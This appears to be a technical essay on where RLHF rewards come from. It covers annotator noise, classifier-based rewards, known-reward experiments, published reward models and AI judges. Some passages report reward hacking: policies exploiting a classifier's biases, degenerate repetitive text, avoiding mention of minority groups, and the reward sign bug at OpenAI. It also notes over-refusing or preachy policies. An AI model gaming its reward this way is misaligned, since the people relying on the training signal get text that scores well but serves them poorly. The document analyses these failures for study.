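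The calculation treats disagreement as random error, but there are good reasons to doubt that it is random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without holding a real opinion, or construct one on the spot from cues in the question. In two RLHF datasets, they found that inconsistency pushed the ratings in a particular direction. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points out of 100. Filtering also changes whose opinions remain, so the new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Either way, what a reward model learns from these ratings would depend heavily on which annotators were kept.

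Readers can seldom check how serious this is for a given model. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) cites a review that found no agreement statistics in the methods sections of most major RLHF papers. Publishing each annotator's choices would help, as *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) recommends. Its example is the HelpSteer2 dataset, which originally contained only the average of five people's scores and now includes the individual ones. Even then, a choice between two responses doesn't show the reason for it. One person may reject an answer as rude and another as wrong, and both record the same preference. Lambert adds that annotators can favour long answers, or judge by the opening words, without being told to.

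### How much of the data is still human?

Buying human preferences in 2026 takes planning as well as money. According to Lambert, data companies schedule their workers weeks ahead, especially for mathematics and code, and a buyer whose model isn't ready can't just postpone. The buyer may pay for comparisons between responses from a model it no longer trusts. Labels that don't fit straight into the training pipeline often become outdated. Large developers can absorb this. Meta, for example, collected preferences for Llama 2 in 14 stages. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) notes that for many others, having people repeatedly label fresh output is intractable.

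It is hard to find out how common relabelling is. Wolf and colleagues describe it as widely adopted in industry, while Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, say the standard industry practice is to rely on existing preference data, and neither offers a survey. Lambert reports that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has been released with both its complete human preference data and the method used to collect them. Much of the human effort now goes into writing prompts and into tasks at the limit of what models can do.

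When researchers describe their methods, people often supervise the AI labellers. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, relabelled a set of human-verified comparisons in several ways. Language models with human guidance and retrieved examples matched the verified labels better than either language models or people alone. Many pairs remained ambiguous even to trained annotators. In a 300-sample test in *TaP* (2025), people agreed with one another nearly 80% of the time, and language models did so more than 90% of the time. Agreement between a person and a model reached 90.33% at best.

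These figures make AI labels look attractive for relabelling, since a model can judge every new batch within hours. But two language models may agree because they share a bias, such as a bias towards long answers, and a policy can exploit a bias more easily when it is consistent. Mistakes in human labels are more varied, unless the annotators all rely on the same shortcut.

Developers can also get more from old human labels by choosing which ones to use. Krishna and Sahoo refitted a GPT-2 policy's reward model on 2,000 existing comparisons whose responses resembled the policy's current style. After two rounds, policies trained with four versions of this method won 53% to 59% of matchups against a policy whose reward model had used 2,000 random pairs. Two of them also won 55% against a policy whose reward model had used 75,000 pairs. An AI judge decided the winners, and the policy was tiny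 by current standards. The method also needs old responses that resemble the new ones, so it helps little once the policy writes something unlike any labelled response.

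## How is an existing classifier turned into a reward?

A classifier gives a text one score per label, but PPO and GRPO need a single number per response that is higher for better responses. A few lines of code can convert the label scores into that number, so a developer who can't pay for repeated labelling can have a reward running the same day. The conversion involves several choices, and a bad one can ruin a training run without causing an error message.

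### Label and sign

Many classifiers offer more labels than a developer needs. Perspective has separate scores for toxicity, insults, threats, profanity and other attributes, and the scores for a single text can differ. Hugging Face's tutorial *Detoxifying a Language Model using PPO* reproduces a news passage from RealToxicityPrompts in which a police officer takes cocaine from a suspect during a strip search. Nobody in the passage makes a threat, but its threat score is 0.31, higher than its toxicity score of 0.17. If the reward is 1 minus the score, the passage gets 0.83 under the toxicity label and 0.69 under the threat label.

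Perspective's score rises with toxicity, so the developer has to subtract it. Other classifiers output one number per label, and the developer has to select the right one by its position. The tutorial's code takes the number in position 0, which for its hate-speech model means "neutral". Using position 1 instead would reward hate speech, but the program would still run without errors. The mistake wouldn't be visible in the training log either, because training increases whatever reward the code computes.

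At OpenAI, the bug that trained a policy to write sexually explicit text went unnoticed until the run had finished, because the researchers were asleep. Ziegler and colleagues write that reversing the reward would usually produce incoherent text, and they attribute the fluent result to the KL penalty's having changed sign as well. This explanation is puzzling. Reversing both terms of their formula gives

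−r(x, y) + β · log[ π(y|x) / ρ(y|x) ]

which pays the policy for moving away from the starting model, so the account probably leaves out some detail of the code. The researchers suggest letting any labeller halt a training run, as workers at Toyota can by pulling a cord. But a run with a classifier has no labellers to notice that something is wrong. The developer can instead score a few plainly good and plainly bad responses before training, and read samples from the policy while it trains.

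### With or without the prompt

Ziegler and colleagues gave the classifier both the book excerpt and the continuation in their sentiment task. Wu and colleagues gave Perspective only the policy's output. Hugging Face also left out the prompt when it measured how toxic its candidate models were.

A classifier trained on single comments is poorly suited to scoring a policy's replies, whether it receives the reply alone or together with the user's message. Suppose a user writes something hateful and the policy replies "Yes, exactly." The reply alone contains nothing hateful for the classifier to detect. If the classifier receives both, the user's words may dominate the score, so that a polite objection scores about as badly as agreement and the policy learns little from the difference.

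### Probability, logit or verdict

The developer also has to choose the reward's scale. The reward can be the classifier's logit (the log odds that a response is safe), the probability that the response is safe, the logarithm of that probability, or 1 for "safe" and 0 for "unsafe".

| Logit for "safe" | Probability | Log of the probability | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.0025 | −6.00 | 0 |
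| −2 | 0.119 | −2.13 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.881 | −0.13 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | −0.0025 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | −0.00005 | 1 |

A reward equal to the classifier's probability that a response is safe flattens at both ends. Raising the logit from 2 to 6 adds 0.117 to this reward, but raising it from 6 to 10 adds only 0.0024. If the logit itself is the reward, each of these changes adds 4. A reward equal to the logarithm of the probability is steep for unsafe responses and nearly flat for safe ones.

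The choice between probability and logit matters more with a KL penalty. In the optimal policy, a reward gap between two responses multiplies their relative probability by e^(gap/β). Suppose β = 0.1 and two responses have logits of 10 and 6. If the reward is the probability, the first response gains a factor of only 1.02 over the second. If the reward is the logit, the factor is e^40, or about 2 × 10^17. Few developers would want that much pressure to replace an almost certainly safe response with a slightly more certain one. A logit reward therefore needs a much larger β or some rescaling.

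Ziegler and colleagues avoided choosing β by hand in some runs. They picked a target for the KL divergence and adjusted β after each batch:

error = clip( (KL − target) / target, −0.2, 0.2 )

new β = β · (1 + 0.1 · error)

If the divergence is twice the target, the error is capped at 0.2 and β rises by 2%. If the divergence stays that high, β doubles after about 35 batches. *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022) used this kind of controller when training GPT-2 to complete film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the reward and divergence targets of 0.02, 0.05, 0.1 and infinity. A controller largely removes the problem of an unfamiliar scale, but the developer still has to decide how far the policy may move.

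Logits are popular because the policy learns little from a flat reward. Hugging Face tried the probability of "neutral", the logarithm of the toxicity score and the raw logit, and reports that training converged most smoothly with the logit, though it gives no figures for the other two. *Beyond Sparse Rewards* (2024) also used a logit, for the "positive" class of a small classifier trained on IMDb reviews. The drawback is that a logit reward doesn't level off, so the policy can keep increasing its reward by making its text more emphatically neutral or positive, long after a reader would stop noticing any improvement.

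Hugging Face's tutorial uses only the classifier's neutral output as the reward, although the classifier's probabilities depend on the difference between its neutral and hate outputs. Suppose these outputs are 3 and −3 for one response and 5 and 6 for another. The first response has a 99.8% probability of being neutral and the second only 27%, yet the second gets the higher reward, 5 against 3. The two outputs usually move in opposite directions, so such cases may be rare in ordinary text, but training a policy to maximize the reward could still produce them. Subtracting the hate output from the neutral output removes the problem and gives the log odds, which Ziegler and colleagues used.

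With a 0/1 reward, the policy gains nothing by pushing a response further past the classifier's threshold. But this reward can also leave GRPO with no training signal. If the classifier labels all eight responses in a group safe, each reward equals the mean of 1, so every advantage is 0. If one of the eight is unsafe, the seven safe responses get an advantage of 0.38 each and the unsafe one gets −2.65. Mixed groups become rarer as training succeeds. A policy that is safe 90% of the time produces an all-safe group of eight in 43% of cases, and one that is safe 99% of the time does so in 92%. At 99%, most of the computing time goes to prompts from which the policy learns nothing.

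Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, suspect that this effect hurt their results. They trained a policy to rewrite toxic comments, first on human rewrites and then with GRPO. Their combined quality score was 69.6 when the first stage used 20% of the available rewrites and about 67.3 when it used 30% or 40%. They suggest that the policy trained on more rewrites produced more groups in which every response was right. That explanation would fit a 0/1 reward better, because their reward was the sum of two continuous scores and the responses in a group would rarely tie exactly.

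### Fluency, meaning and helpfulness

A toxicity or sentiment classifier isn't trained to judge writing quality. When Ziegler and colleagues trained against their review classifier without a KL penalty, the policy produced strings such as "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Simple rules can supplement the penalty. In the style tasks with human labels, they gave a fixed reward of −1 to continuations with no full stop in the last third of the text.

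The KL penalty can't ensure that a response is useful. For example, "I'd rather not discuss that" is fluent, harmless and likely under the starting model, but it doesn't help the user. If the developer also wants helpful answers, the reward has to include a measure of helpfulness. Hugging Face recommends using the toxicity reward as an additional signal alongside human feedback, in which case a preference-trained reward model would score everything else.

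Rewriting toxic comments shows clearly why a second reward matters, because the policy could replace every insult with a remark about the weather. Yu and colleagues therefore rewarded an output o, written in place of a comment s, with

R(s, o) = λ · NonToxic(o) + Sim(s, o)

NonToxic is the probability a classifier assigns to the output being harmless. Sim measures how close the output's meaning is to the original's, using a pretrained model that turns sentences into vectors. Yu and colleagues trained the classifier themselves, but on an existing dataset, so the reward needed no new annotation.

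To use invented scores, a faithful, polite rewrite might get 0.95 for harmlessness and 0.80 for similarity, a remark about the weather 0.99 and 0.10, and an unchanged copy of the insult 0.05 and 1.00. With λ = 1, the rewrite gets the highest reward, 1.75, compared with 1.09 for the weather remark and 1.05 for the copy. The copy gets the highest reward if λ is below about 0.22, and the weather remark does if λ is above 17.5. The second reward therefore favors the rewrite only when λ is between these limits, which depend on the scales of both scores.

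The method worked fairly well on Llama 3.1 8B. After training on a fifth of the human rewrites and then with GRPO, 96.0% of the model's outputs counted as non-toxic, compared with 86.1% after supervised training on all the rewrites. Yu and colleagues measured this with a different classifier from the one in the reward, so the gain wasn't limited to the classifier used in training. Similarity was almost the same, at 82.4 compared with 83.1. Grammatical acceptability, which the reward didn't include, fell from 93.1% to 88.4%, though the human rewrites scored only 88.2%.

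The similarity term may also have discouraged refusals, because a refusal contains no insult but has little in common with the comment it was meant to rewrite. Llama declined to rewrite 278 of the 671 test comments without any training, and 99 after GRPO alone.

Developers may also need to keep the policy from avoiding certain subjects. Faal, Schmitt and Yu (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that toxicity classifiers often label harmless text as toxic when it mentions a frequently attacked group, such as Muslims or Black people. A policy can therefore raise its reward by not mentioning these groups. A KL penalty would only slow this down, because text about other subjects can be just as fluent. Faal and colleagues instead trained the classifier on about 1.8 million human-labelled comments from Jigsaw, using several related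 tasks at once to reduce the bias, and then used it to train a small GPT-2.

They also had a neat way to do without a value model. For each prompt, the policy wrote one response by sampling and another by always choosing the most probable token, and the advantage was

A = R(sampled response) − R(most-probable-token response)

Training made the sampled response more likely only if the classifier scored it higher than the policy's default answer. Faal and colleagues report lower toxicity than earlier methods, including on prompts about social groups, but their evidence comes from automatic metrics.

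### Hugging Face's detoxification recipe

In the tutorial, Hugging Face's staff used the neutral logit of the Dynabench hate-speech model as the reward for three policies with 125 million, 2.7 billion and 6 billion parameters.

The first difficulty was finding enough toxic text. Four small models averaged toxicity scores between 0.008 and 0.020 on a sample of RealToxicityPrompts, so there was little to correct. The team picked the most toxic of the four, GPT-Neo 125M, as its smallest policy and kept only prompts with toxicity scores above 0.3. It then used the first 10 to 15 tokens of each prompt, because longer openings led to more toxic text. The choice of prompts mattered as much as the classifier here, because nearly every response to ordinary prompts would have had a high neutral score from the start.

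For the test, each policy received toxic comments from a different dataset and generated 30 tokens. The table gives the mean toxicity score over 400 samples.

| Policy | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 125M | 0.163 | 0.115 | −29% |
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 0.188 | 0.092 | −51% |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.170 | 0.151 | −11% |

The scores had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.32 across samples, so if the 400 samples are independent, the standard error of each change is about 0.02. The drop of 0.097 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model is then far too large to be chance, and the drop of 0.048 for the smallest model probably is too. The drop of 0.019 for GPT-J could be chance. The tutorial calls the GPT-J result less clear and suggests larger batches and fewer frozen layers.

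The tutorial scored the outputs with the toxicity metric from Hugging Face's Evaluate library but doesn't specify which model the metric used. According to Hugging Face's *Measurement Card for Toxicity*, the default is the Dynabench hate-speech model. So the same classifier very probably supplied the reward and measured the improvement.

If so, the table shows that PPO improved two of the three policies' scores from the Dynabench model on new prompts. It doesn't show whether a person would find the text less hateful. The tutorial reports no fluency measure or human ratings, and it advises developers to check fairness and diversity before using the models.

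### Perspective by the response and by the sentence

Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether a policy learns faster if the reward arrives more often. In the simpler of their two versions, the policy finishes its text y and receives one reward:

R(y) = 1 − Perspective(y)

In the other, Perspective scores the text again after each sentence, and the reward for sentence j is the drop in toxicity that it caused:

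R_j = Perspective(y_1 … y_(j−1)) − Perspective(y_1 … y_j)

Suppose the text so far scores 0.10 after the first sentence, 0.60 after the second and 0.55 after the third. If an empty text counts as 0, the three sentences receive rewards of −0.10, −0.50 and +0.05. The second sentence receives nearly all of the penalty, whereas with a single reward of 0.45 at the end, the value model would have to learn which sentence lowered the reward.

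The sentence rewards add up to −0.55, which is 1 less than the single reward. The intermediate scores cancel, so the gap is the same for any text, and both versions rank complete texts in the same order. Only the timing of the rewards differs, so the experiment is a clean test of timing, since neither policy had better information about what counts as toxic.

The policy was GPT-2 Large, which continued openings from RealToxicityPrompts by up to 48 tokens. The researchers added a KL penalty for each token. For each test prompt, they took the highest toxicity score among four samples, and they averaged their results over three runs. They also measured perplexity under a larger GPT-2 as a rough sign of fluency. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable.

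| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without further training | 0.192 | 9.58 |
| GeDi | 0.154 | 24.78 |
| DExperts | 0.136 | 22.83 |
| PPO, one reward per response | 0.130 | 11.75 |
| PPO, one reward per sentence | 0.081 | 9.77 |

Giving one reward per response lowered toxicity by 32%, while giving one per sentence lowered it by 58% with almost no loss of fluency. Scoring each sentence required more calls to Perspective for each training example.

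The test scores also came from Perspective (the paper says "PERPLEXITY API" here, evidently a slip). Both PPO runs were trained on Perspective's score, so the comparison between them is fair and gives good evidence that frequent rewards help. The comparison with GeDi and DExperts is less fair, because those methods steer GPT-2 with auxiliary language models as it generates text and were not trained against Perspective's score. No people rated the detoxified text, so the figures don't show how much less toxic a reader would find it.

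### When the classifier defines success

Wu and colleagues and Hugging Face used a classifier as a stand-in for what they cared about. Researchers who study training methods sometimes treat the classifier's score as the goal itself. They then know the correct score for every response, which they never do when the goal is to match human judgment, and can measure how much of the scoring a method fails to recover.

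In their simulated sentiment task, Ziegler and colleagues replaced the human labeller with the Amazon review classifier. It always chose the continuation with the highest score, so its choices didn't record how large the margin was. Even so, training with a reward model fitted to 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices worked almost as well as training directly on the classifier's score, and early progress was sometimes faster.

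These numbers don't predict how many human labels a developer needs. The simulated labeller never contradicts itself, unlike the people in the same project. On the other hand, 5,000 human choices were enough to produce a policy that people preferred to the original model, because that is an easier test than nearly matching a known reward.

With a known reward, researchers can also calculate how well the best possible policy would do. Ziegler and colleagues sampled many continuations from the starting model ρ and weighted each by e^(r/β), following the formula for the best policy. Suppose β is 1 and there are only two continuations, equally likely at first, with rewards of 1 and 3. The weights give the better one a probability of 88%, for an average reward of 2.76. After 2 million continuations, PPO was still well short of the optimum calculated this way, though longer training closed most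 of the gap. The method works only near the starting model, because at a larger KL divergence the best continuations are so rare under ρ that sampling would almost never find them.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) used an existing sentiment classifier as the known reward in the experiment that introduced DPO. The policy's task was to continue the opening of an IMDb film review with positive sentiment. The classifier labelled six pairs of continuations for each of 25,000 openings, drawn from four continuations per opening, for a total of 150,000 pairs. It later scored the trained policies as well.

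The researchers ran each method with several settings and plotted the average score against the KL divergence from the starting model, because a policy can usually get more reward by moving further from that model. A method is better if it scores higher at the same divergence. DPO scored highest at every divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that received the classifier's score directly.

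PPO had the exact reward, so a poor reward model can't explain why it did worse than a method that had only the labelled pairs. The problem must have been the optimisation, as it was in Ziegler and colleagues' task, where PPO fell short of the calculated optimum. The size of the difference may depend on how carefully the researchers tuned each method.

Other researchers have adopted this set-up because it costs little and is repeatable. *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024) used the same sentiment classifier as the true reward to test a set of new training losses at six values of β from 0.025 to 1. Unlike the paper's other tasks, this one did not need a language model as a judge. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (2024) also compared methods on known sentiment and toxicity rewards.

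In all these experiments, success is defined by the classifier's score, so the classifier can't be wrong. The experiments can therefore measure what a method loses when it learns a known reward from comparisons or optimises that reward imperfectly, but not whether people would want the reward. Ziegler and colleagues could answer that only because they also asked people, who clearly preferred the policy trained on human choices.

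### A reward made of word ratings

Marks, Abdullah and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models*, wanted a known reward so that they could look for traces of it inside the trained policy. They used VADER's word ratings. The policy completed the opening of an IMDb review, and the whole text s, opening included, earned

Reward(s) = clip( (1/5) · Σ V(word), −10, +10 )

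where V(word) is the word's VADER rating. The limits were necessary because PPO training collapsed without them.

This formula leaves out VADER's rules for combining words. "Not good" scores about −0.34 under the full method, but here "good" contributes 1.9 / 5 = +0.38 and "not" contributes nothing. Repeating a positive word also raises the reward. "Great" has a rating of 3.1, so seventeen uses are enough to reach the maximum. The formula would be a very poor guide to good film reviews, but the researchers needed a reward whose value they could look up for every word.

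The researchers trained three small models with 70 to 160 million parameters and recorded the activity of the five layers that training had changed most. They used a sparse autoencoder, a type of neural network, to break this activity down into simpler features. They then wrote sentences that differed in one word, such as "That movie was" followed by "great", "okay" or "awful", and trained a probe (a small regression model) to predict a word's reward from the features. If a model had learned the ratings, the probe's predictions should rank words much as VADER does.

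The probes' ranking of words barely matched the ranking by true ratings. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.093 for the best of the three models and 0.042 and 0.023 for the others. A tau of 0.093 means that the probe put about 55% of word pairs in the right order. Only this result was statistically significant, and Marks and colleagues describe the correlation as high, which overstates it. The probes were better at telling positive words from negative ones, classifying 76% to 82% of the positive words and 84% to 92% of the negative words correctly. They misclassified "precious", for example, with a predicted value of −0.81 against a true rating of 2.7.

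These errors have two possible explanations, even though the reward is known. The policy may never have learned the rating of "precious", or it may have learned it in a form that the probe couldn't detect. Marks and colleagues found that predictions were better for words the policy used often, which suggests that the policy learned little about rare words.

The successes are ambiguous too, because a language model learns during pretraining that "great" is positive and "awful" is negative. The experiment's baseline was a probe with random weights rather than a probe trained on the original model, so some or all of what the probes detected may have been there before the policy received any reward.

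## Which other rewards need no new annotation?

A toxicity classifier or a list of rated words measures one narrow property of a text. A developer who wants to reward the general quality of an answer, but has no budget for labels, can download an existing reward model, have another language model judge the answers, or write rules for a model to apply. All three still depend on human work, but the developer does much less of it.

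### Published reward models

A published reward model is already trained on preference comparisons, so the developer only has to run it. It scores whole responses for general quality, so it is a closer substitute for new labels than a toxicity classifier. But its training comparisons used text from other models, and the labellers followed someone else's guidelines.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* describes how Skywork AI made such models. The team gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million. It used these to train eight reward models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, on the standard Bradley-Terry loss. The team spent most of its effort deciding which labels to trust.

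People took part only in the first stage, which covered about a million pairs over eight rounds. Annotators checked labels under a strict protocol. They had to use a search engine for factual claims and could consult AI assistants, but the final judgment was theirs. Language models labelled other pairs. In each round, the team trained a reward model on the AI-labelled pairs, tested it on the human-labelled ones, and looked for new pairs that resembled its mistakes. If the reward model gave the annotator's choice a probability of p, the number of similar pairs to fetch was

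k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5, and otherwise 8 · (1 − p), rounded up

A wrong prediction therefore led to eight new pairs, a hesitant correct prediction (p = 0.6) to four, and a confident correct prediction (p = 0.95) to one. Several language models then voted on the label of each new pair, with similar human-labelled pairs in their prompts as examples.

The second stage covered tens of millions of pairs and involved no people. The team could keep a pair without further checks if the reward model from the first stage agreed with its existing label. Otherwise, the team used the language models to decide. Many of the 26 million labels therefore rest on agreement with that reward model.

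The human work helped most when the annotators had good tools. The team started from a reward model with an average benchmark score of 71.0 and added pairs that people had checked in three different ways. Pairs checked by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two responses raised the score by 0.4 points. The gain was 1.1 points when annotators had AI-written notes on what a good answer needed, and 3.2 points when they used the full protocol. Scores could vary by up to 0.6 points from one batch of pairs to another, so the unaided annotators may have added nothing. In a related test, pairs that language models had filtered without any human examples added only 0.1 points. These tests covered only the first of the eight rounds because repeating the whole process would have taken too long.

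The main 8-billion-parameter model averaged 85.8 over seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. The new models are also less affected by style. One of Skywork's older reward models, with 27 billion parameters, picked the better response 88.9% of the time when style favoured that response, but only 42.1% of the time when style favoured the worse one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing. The new model that Amazon later used as a training reward scored 91.9% and 70.1%, so it still picked the worse response about 30% of the time when style favoured it.

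### Does benchmark accuracy predict training results?

The most accurate reward model on a leaderboard may not train the best policy, though developers often choose it on the assumption that it will. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports early evidence of this. Among the top reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, the first such leaderboard, went with worse results after RLHF.

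Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) built *RewardBench 2*, a harder successor to RewardBench, and tested the assumption in two settings. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them unpublished questions from real users. The reward model usually has to rate the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so guessing would score 25%.

One setting was best-of-n sampling, in which a policy writes n responses and the reward model picks one, without any training. The researchers had 113 reward models each pick from 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, a small open model with only supervised fine-tuning. Benchmark accuracy predicted the quality of the picks well, with a correlation of 0.87. The researchers deliberately used a weak policy because stronger ones gave so many correct responses that the choice of reward model made less difference.

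In the other setting, they trained the same policy with PPO against 17 reward models. The table shows six of these runs. Before this training, the policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tests, so they aren't comparable with the PPO scores.

| Model the reward model started from | Preference data | Benchmark accuracy | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
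|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

The benchmark did identify bad reward models, and the lowest-scoring group included some that the researchers had trained on reversed preferences. But once accuracy reached about 50%, further improvement made no visible difference to PPO, as long as the reward model came from the Tulu family and was trained on prompts like those used in PPO.

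The most accurate of the 17 reward models was also the best at picking from 16 responses, but training against it improved the policy by only 0.4 points. It started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct instead of a Tulu model. Two others with the same starting point reached 55.8 and 56.4. The researchers repeated these runs with a weaker KL penalty, and the gap remained.

Malik and colleagues also found that reward models rank text from their own family somewhat higher than other reward models do, which may explain why the family matters so much. A Llama-based reward model might push a Tulu policy towards Llama's writing style, which would use up training without improving the answers. The researchers didn't test whether this bias caused the poor results, but it would fit the success in best-of-n sampling, where the policy doesn't change and the reward model only chooses among its answers.

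Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct both descend from the same pretrained Llama model. The researchers ran PPO only with reward models that used the same tokenizer as the policy, because mixing tokenizers complicates the software. A reward model from an unrelated family might do even worse, or the problem might be specific to these models. Malik and colleagues recommend applying the method behind a top reward model to one's own model, rather than downloading the finished reward model. This is sensible, but it loses much of the convenience of using an off-the-shelf model.

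### Amazon's Rufus-Air

*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Amazon trained a chatbot without commissioning new human labels. Amazon started from the pretrained version of GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 106 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active per token. After supervised fine-tuning on public data, the model went through seven stages of reinforcement learning: reasoning, coding, instruction following, three kinds of tool use, and finally RLHF. RLHF here means training against a learned reward model, in this case the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model built on Qwen3.

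The team put RLHF last because they expected its reward to be the easiest to exploit. Training on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, came first. This order shortens the time the policy trains against the weakest reward. It doesn't protect earlier gains, since every stage changes the same parameters, so the team compared results before and after each stage. Earlier experiments and the computing budget also influenced the order, and the team doesn't claim that it is the best one. They found that instruction-following training gained more after the reasoning stage than directly after supervised fine-tuning. That comparison didn't involve RLHF, so the benefit of putting RLHF last remains a reasonable guess.

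RLHF was meant to make the final answers concise, helpful and harmless. Answers had grown longer over the earlier stages without becoming more useful, and none of those stages had explicitly checked the final answer for harmful or incoherent content.

Finding suitable prompts took several attempts, and three variants failed:

- The full set of prompts from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's 2022 collection of human preferences, damaged other abilities, most visibly coding and instruction following.
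- Prompts from HelpSteer3, a newer and more varied dataset, were hard for the Skywork model to score reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse.
- Prompts about following instructions or using tools didn't work because the Skywork model couldn't reliably tell whether an answer had met a complex set of constraints.

The last failure was predictable from RewardBench 2, where the same reward model chose correctly only about half the time on the part that tests precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u".

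The team chose HH-RLHF and removed examples with missing, empty or otherwise degenerate responses, which left 75,815 prompts. They used only the prompts in training, not the human preference labels. For each prompt, the policy generated five new answers, the Skywork model scored them, and GRPO updated the policy. No person had labelled any text from this policy.

The reward was the raw score, minus a penalty for overlong answers if that score was positive. This is an odd rule for a reward model because the Bradley-Terry loss leaves the zero point arbitrary. An overlong answer with a raw score of 1 loses part of its reward, while an equally long one with a score of −1 loses nothing. Negative scores weren't rare on this dataset. The responses people preferred in HH-RLHF averaged −4.23, though the policy's own answers may have scored much higher.

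The team tested the policy on Arena-Hard v2, a set of difficult, open-ended prompts. Claude Sonnet 4 compared the policy's answers with those of an early version of GPT-4.

| Arena-Hard v2 prompts | Win rate before RLHF | Win rate after RLHF | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard prompts | 83.1% | 89.1% | 6.0 points |
| Creative writing | 38.6% | 53.0% | 14.4 points |

A different model judged the test, so the gains can't just be an increase in the Skywork score. They also came without large losses elsewhere, as three tests of mathematics and instruction following moved by at most 1.3 points. The evidence is still fairly narrow, with one published run, one AI judge and no human ratings. The team also tracked the Skywork score on Arena-Hard prompts during training, so the test was not fully independent if that score influenced which checkpoint they released. In creative writing, the final model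 remained behind the official GLM-4.5-Air, which won 60.3%.

I think Amazon's result is compatible with the one from RewardBench 2, even though the Skywork reward model and the GLM policy come from unrelated families. Malik and colleagues found that a reward model from another family failed to improve scores on tests of skill, and Amazon's skill scores hardly moved either. Amazon's improvement was in an AI judge's preference between open-ended answers. The Amazon team did not run a comparison with a GLM-based reward model, so such a model could have done better.

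None of the benchmarks in Amazon's evaluation measures harmlessness. The only sign that RLHF made the answers safer is a higher score from a reward model that is supposed to prefer safe answers, among other things. That is weak evidence, even though this reward model chose correctly on 94.0% of the safety prompts in RewardBench 2. According to Malik and colleagues, each prompt comes with three responses that comply with the request and a correct one that declines it, so a reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100%. Most recent models already declined these requests, so the researchers took many of the bad responses from deliberately unsafe models or models instructed to misbehave. The 94.0% therefore shows that the reward model can recognise fairly blatant failures, but not that it can train a capable policy to avoid both harmful help and needless refusals.

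### AI judges

An AI judge is a general language model that grades answers according to a prompt. Developers can change what it rewards by editing the prompt, whereas they have to retrain a published reward model to change what that model rewards.

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced human labels on harmlessness with labels from an AI judge. They first had a model revise its own answers to harmful requests according to written principles, and fine-tuned it on the revisions. The fine-tuned model then wrote two answers to each harmful request, and the judge received the request, both answers and one of 16 principles as a multiple-choice question. The judge's probabilities for options "A" and "B" became the training label for a preference model, which learned harmlessness from about 183,000 of these AI comparisons and helpfulness from about 135,000 human ones.

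A label of this kind carries more information than a human click. If the judge gives A a probability q, the loss for the preference model is

loss = −q · log sigmoid(r_A − r_B) − (1 − q) · log sigmoid(r_B − r_A)

The loss is lowest when sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = q. For q = 0.6, the best score gap is 0.41, and widening it further raises the loss. With an ordinary human label, q is 1 and a wider gap always lowers the loss. When Bai and colleagues had the judge write out its reasoning before answering, nearly all its probabilities were close to 0 or 1. They limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, which capped the best score gap at 0.41 and made the trained policy's answers less extreme.

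Crowdworkers found the final policy less harmful than Anthropic's earlier one, which had learned harmlessness from human labels. It was also less evasive and tended to explain its objections instead of just declining. But policies trained for too long became preachy or added stock reassurances to their answers. Human input still included the principles, the helpfulness comparisons, many of the harmful requests and the final evaluation. The researchers had chosen the first-draft principles fairly informally, so the judge's standard reflected the views of a small group.

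*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023) compared AI and human labels more directly. The team trained two policies, one with a reward model fitted to human preferences and the other with a reward model fitted to the preferences of PaLM 2, a Google language model. The human preferences came from existing OpenAI and Anthropic datasets, so neither policy required new human labels. Judges often favour whichever answer comes first, so the team had PaLM 2 judge each pair in both orders and averaged the results. If an answer gets 70% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, its label is 60%.

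People then rated the policies. For summaries and helpful dialogue, the percentages show how often people preferred a policy's answer to the supervised model's. For harmless dialogue, they show the share of answers people considered harmless.

| Task | Human labels | AI labels | Supervised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 73% | 71% | n/a |
| Helpful dialogue | 64% | 63% | n/a |
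| Harmless dialogue | 76% | 88% | 64% |

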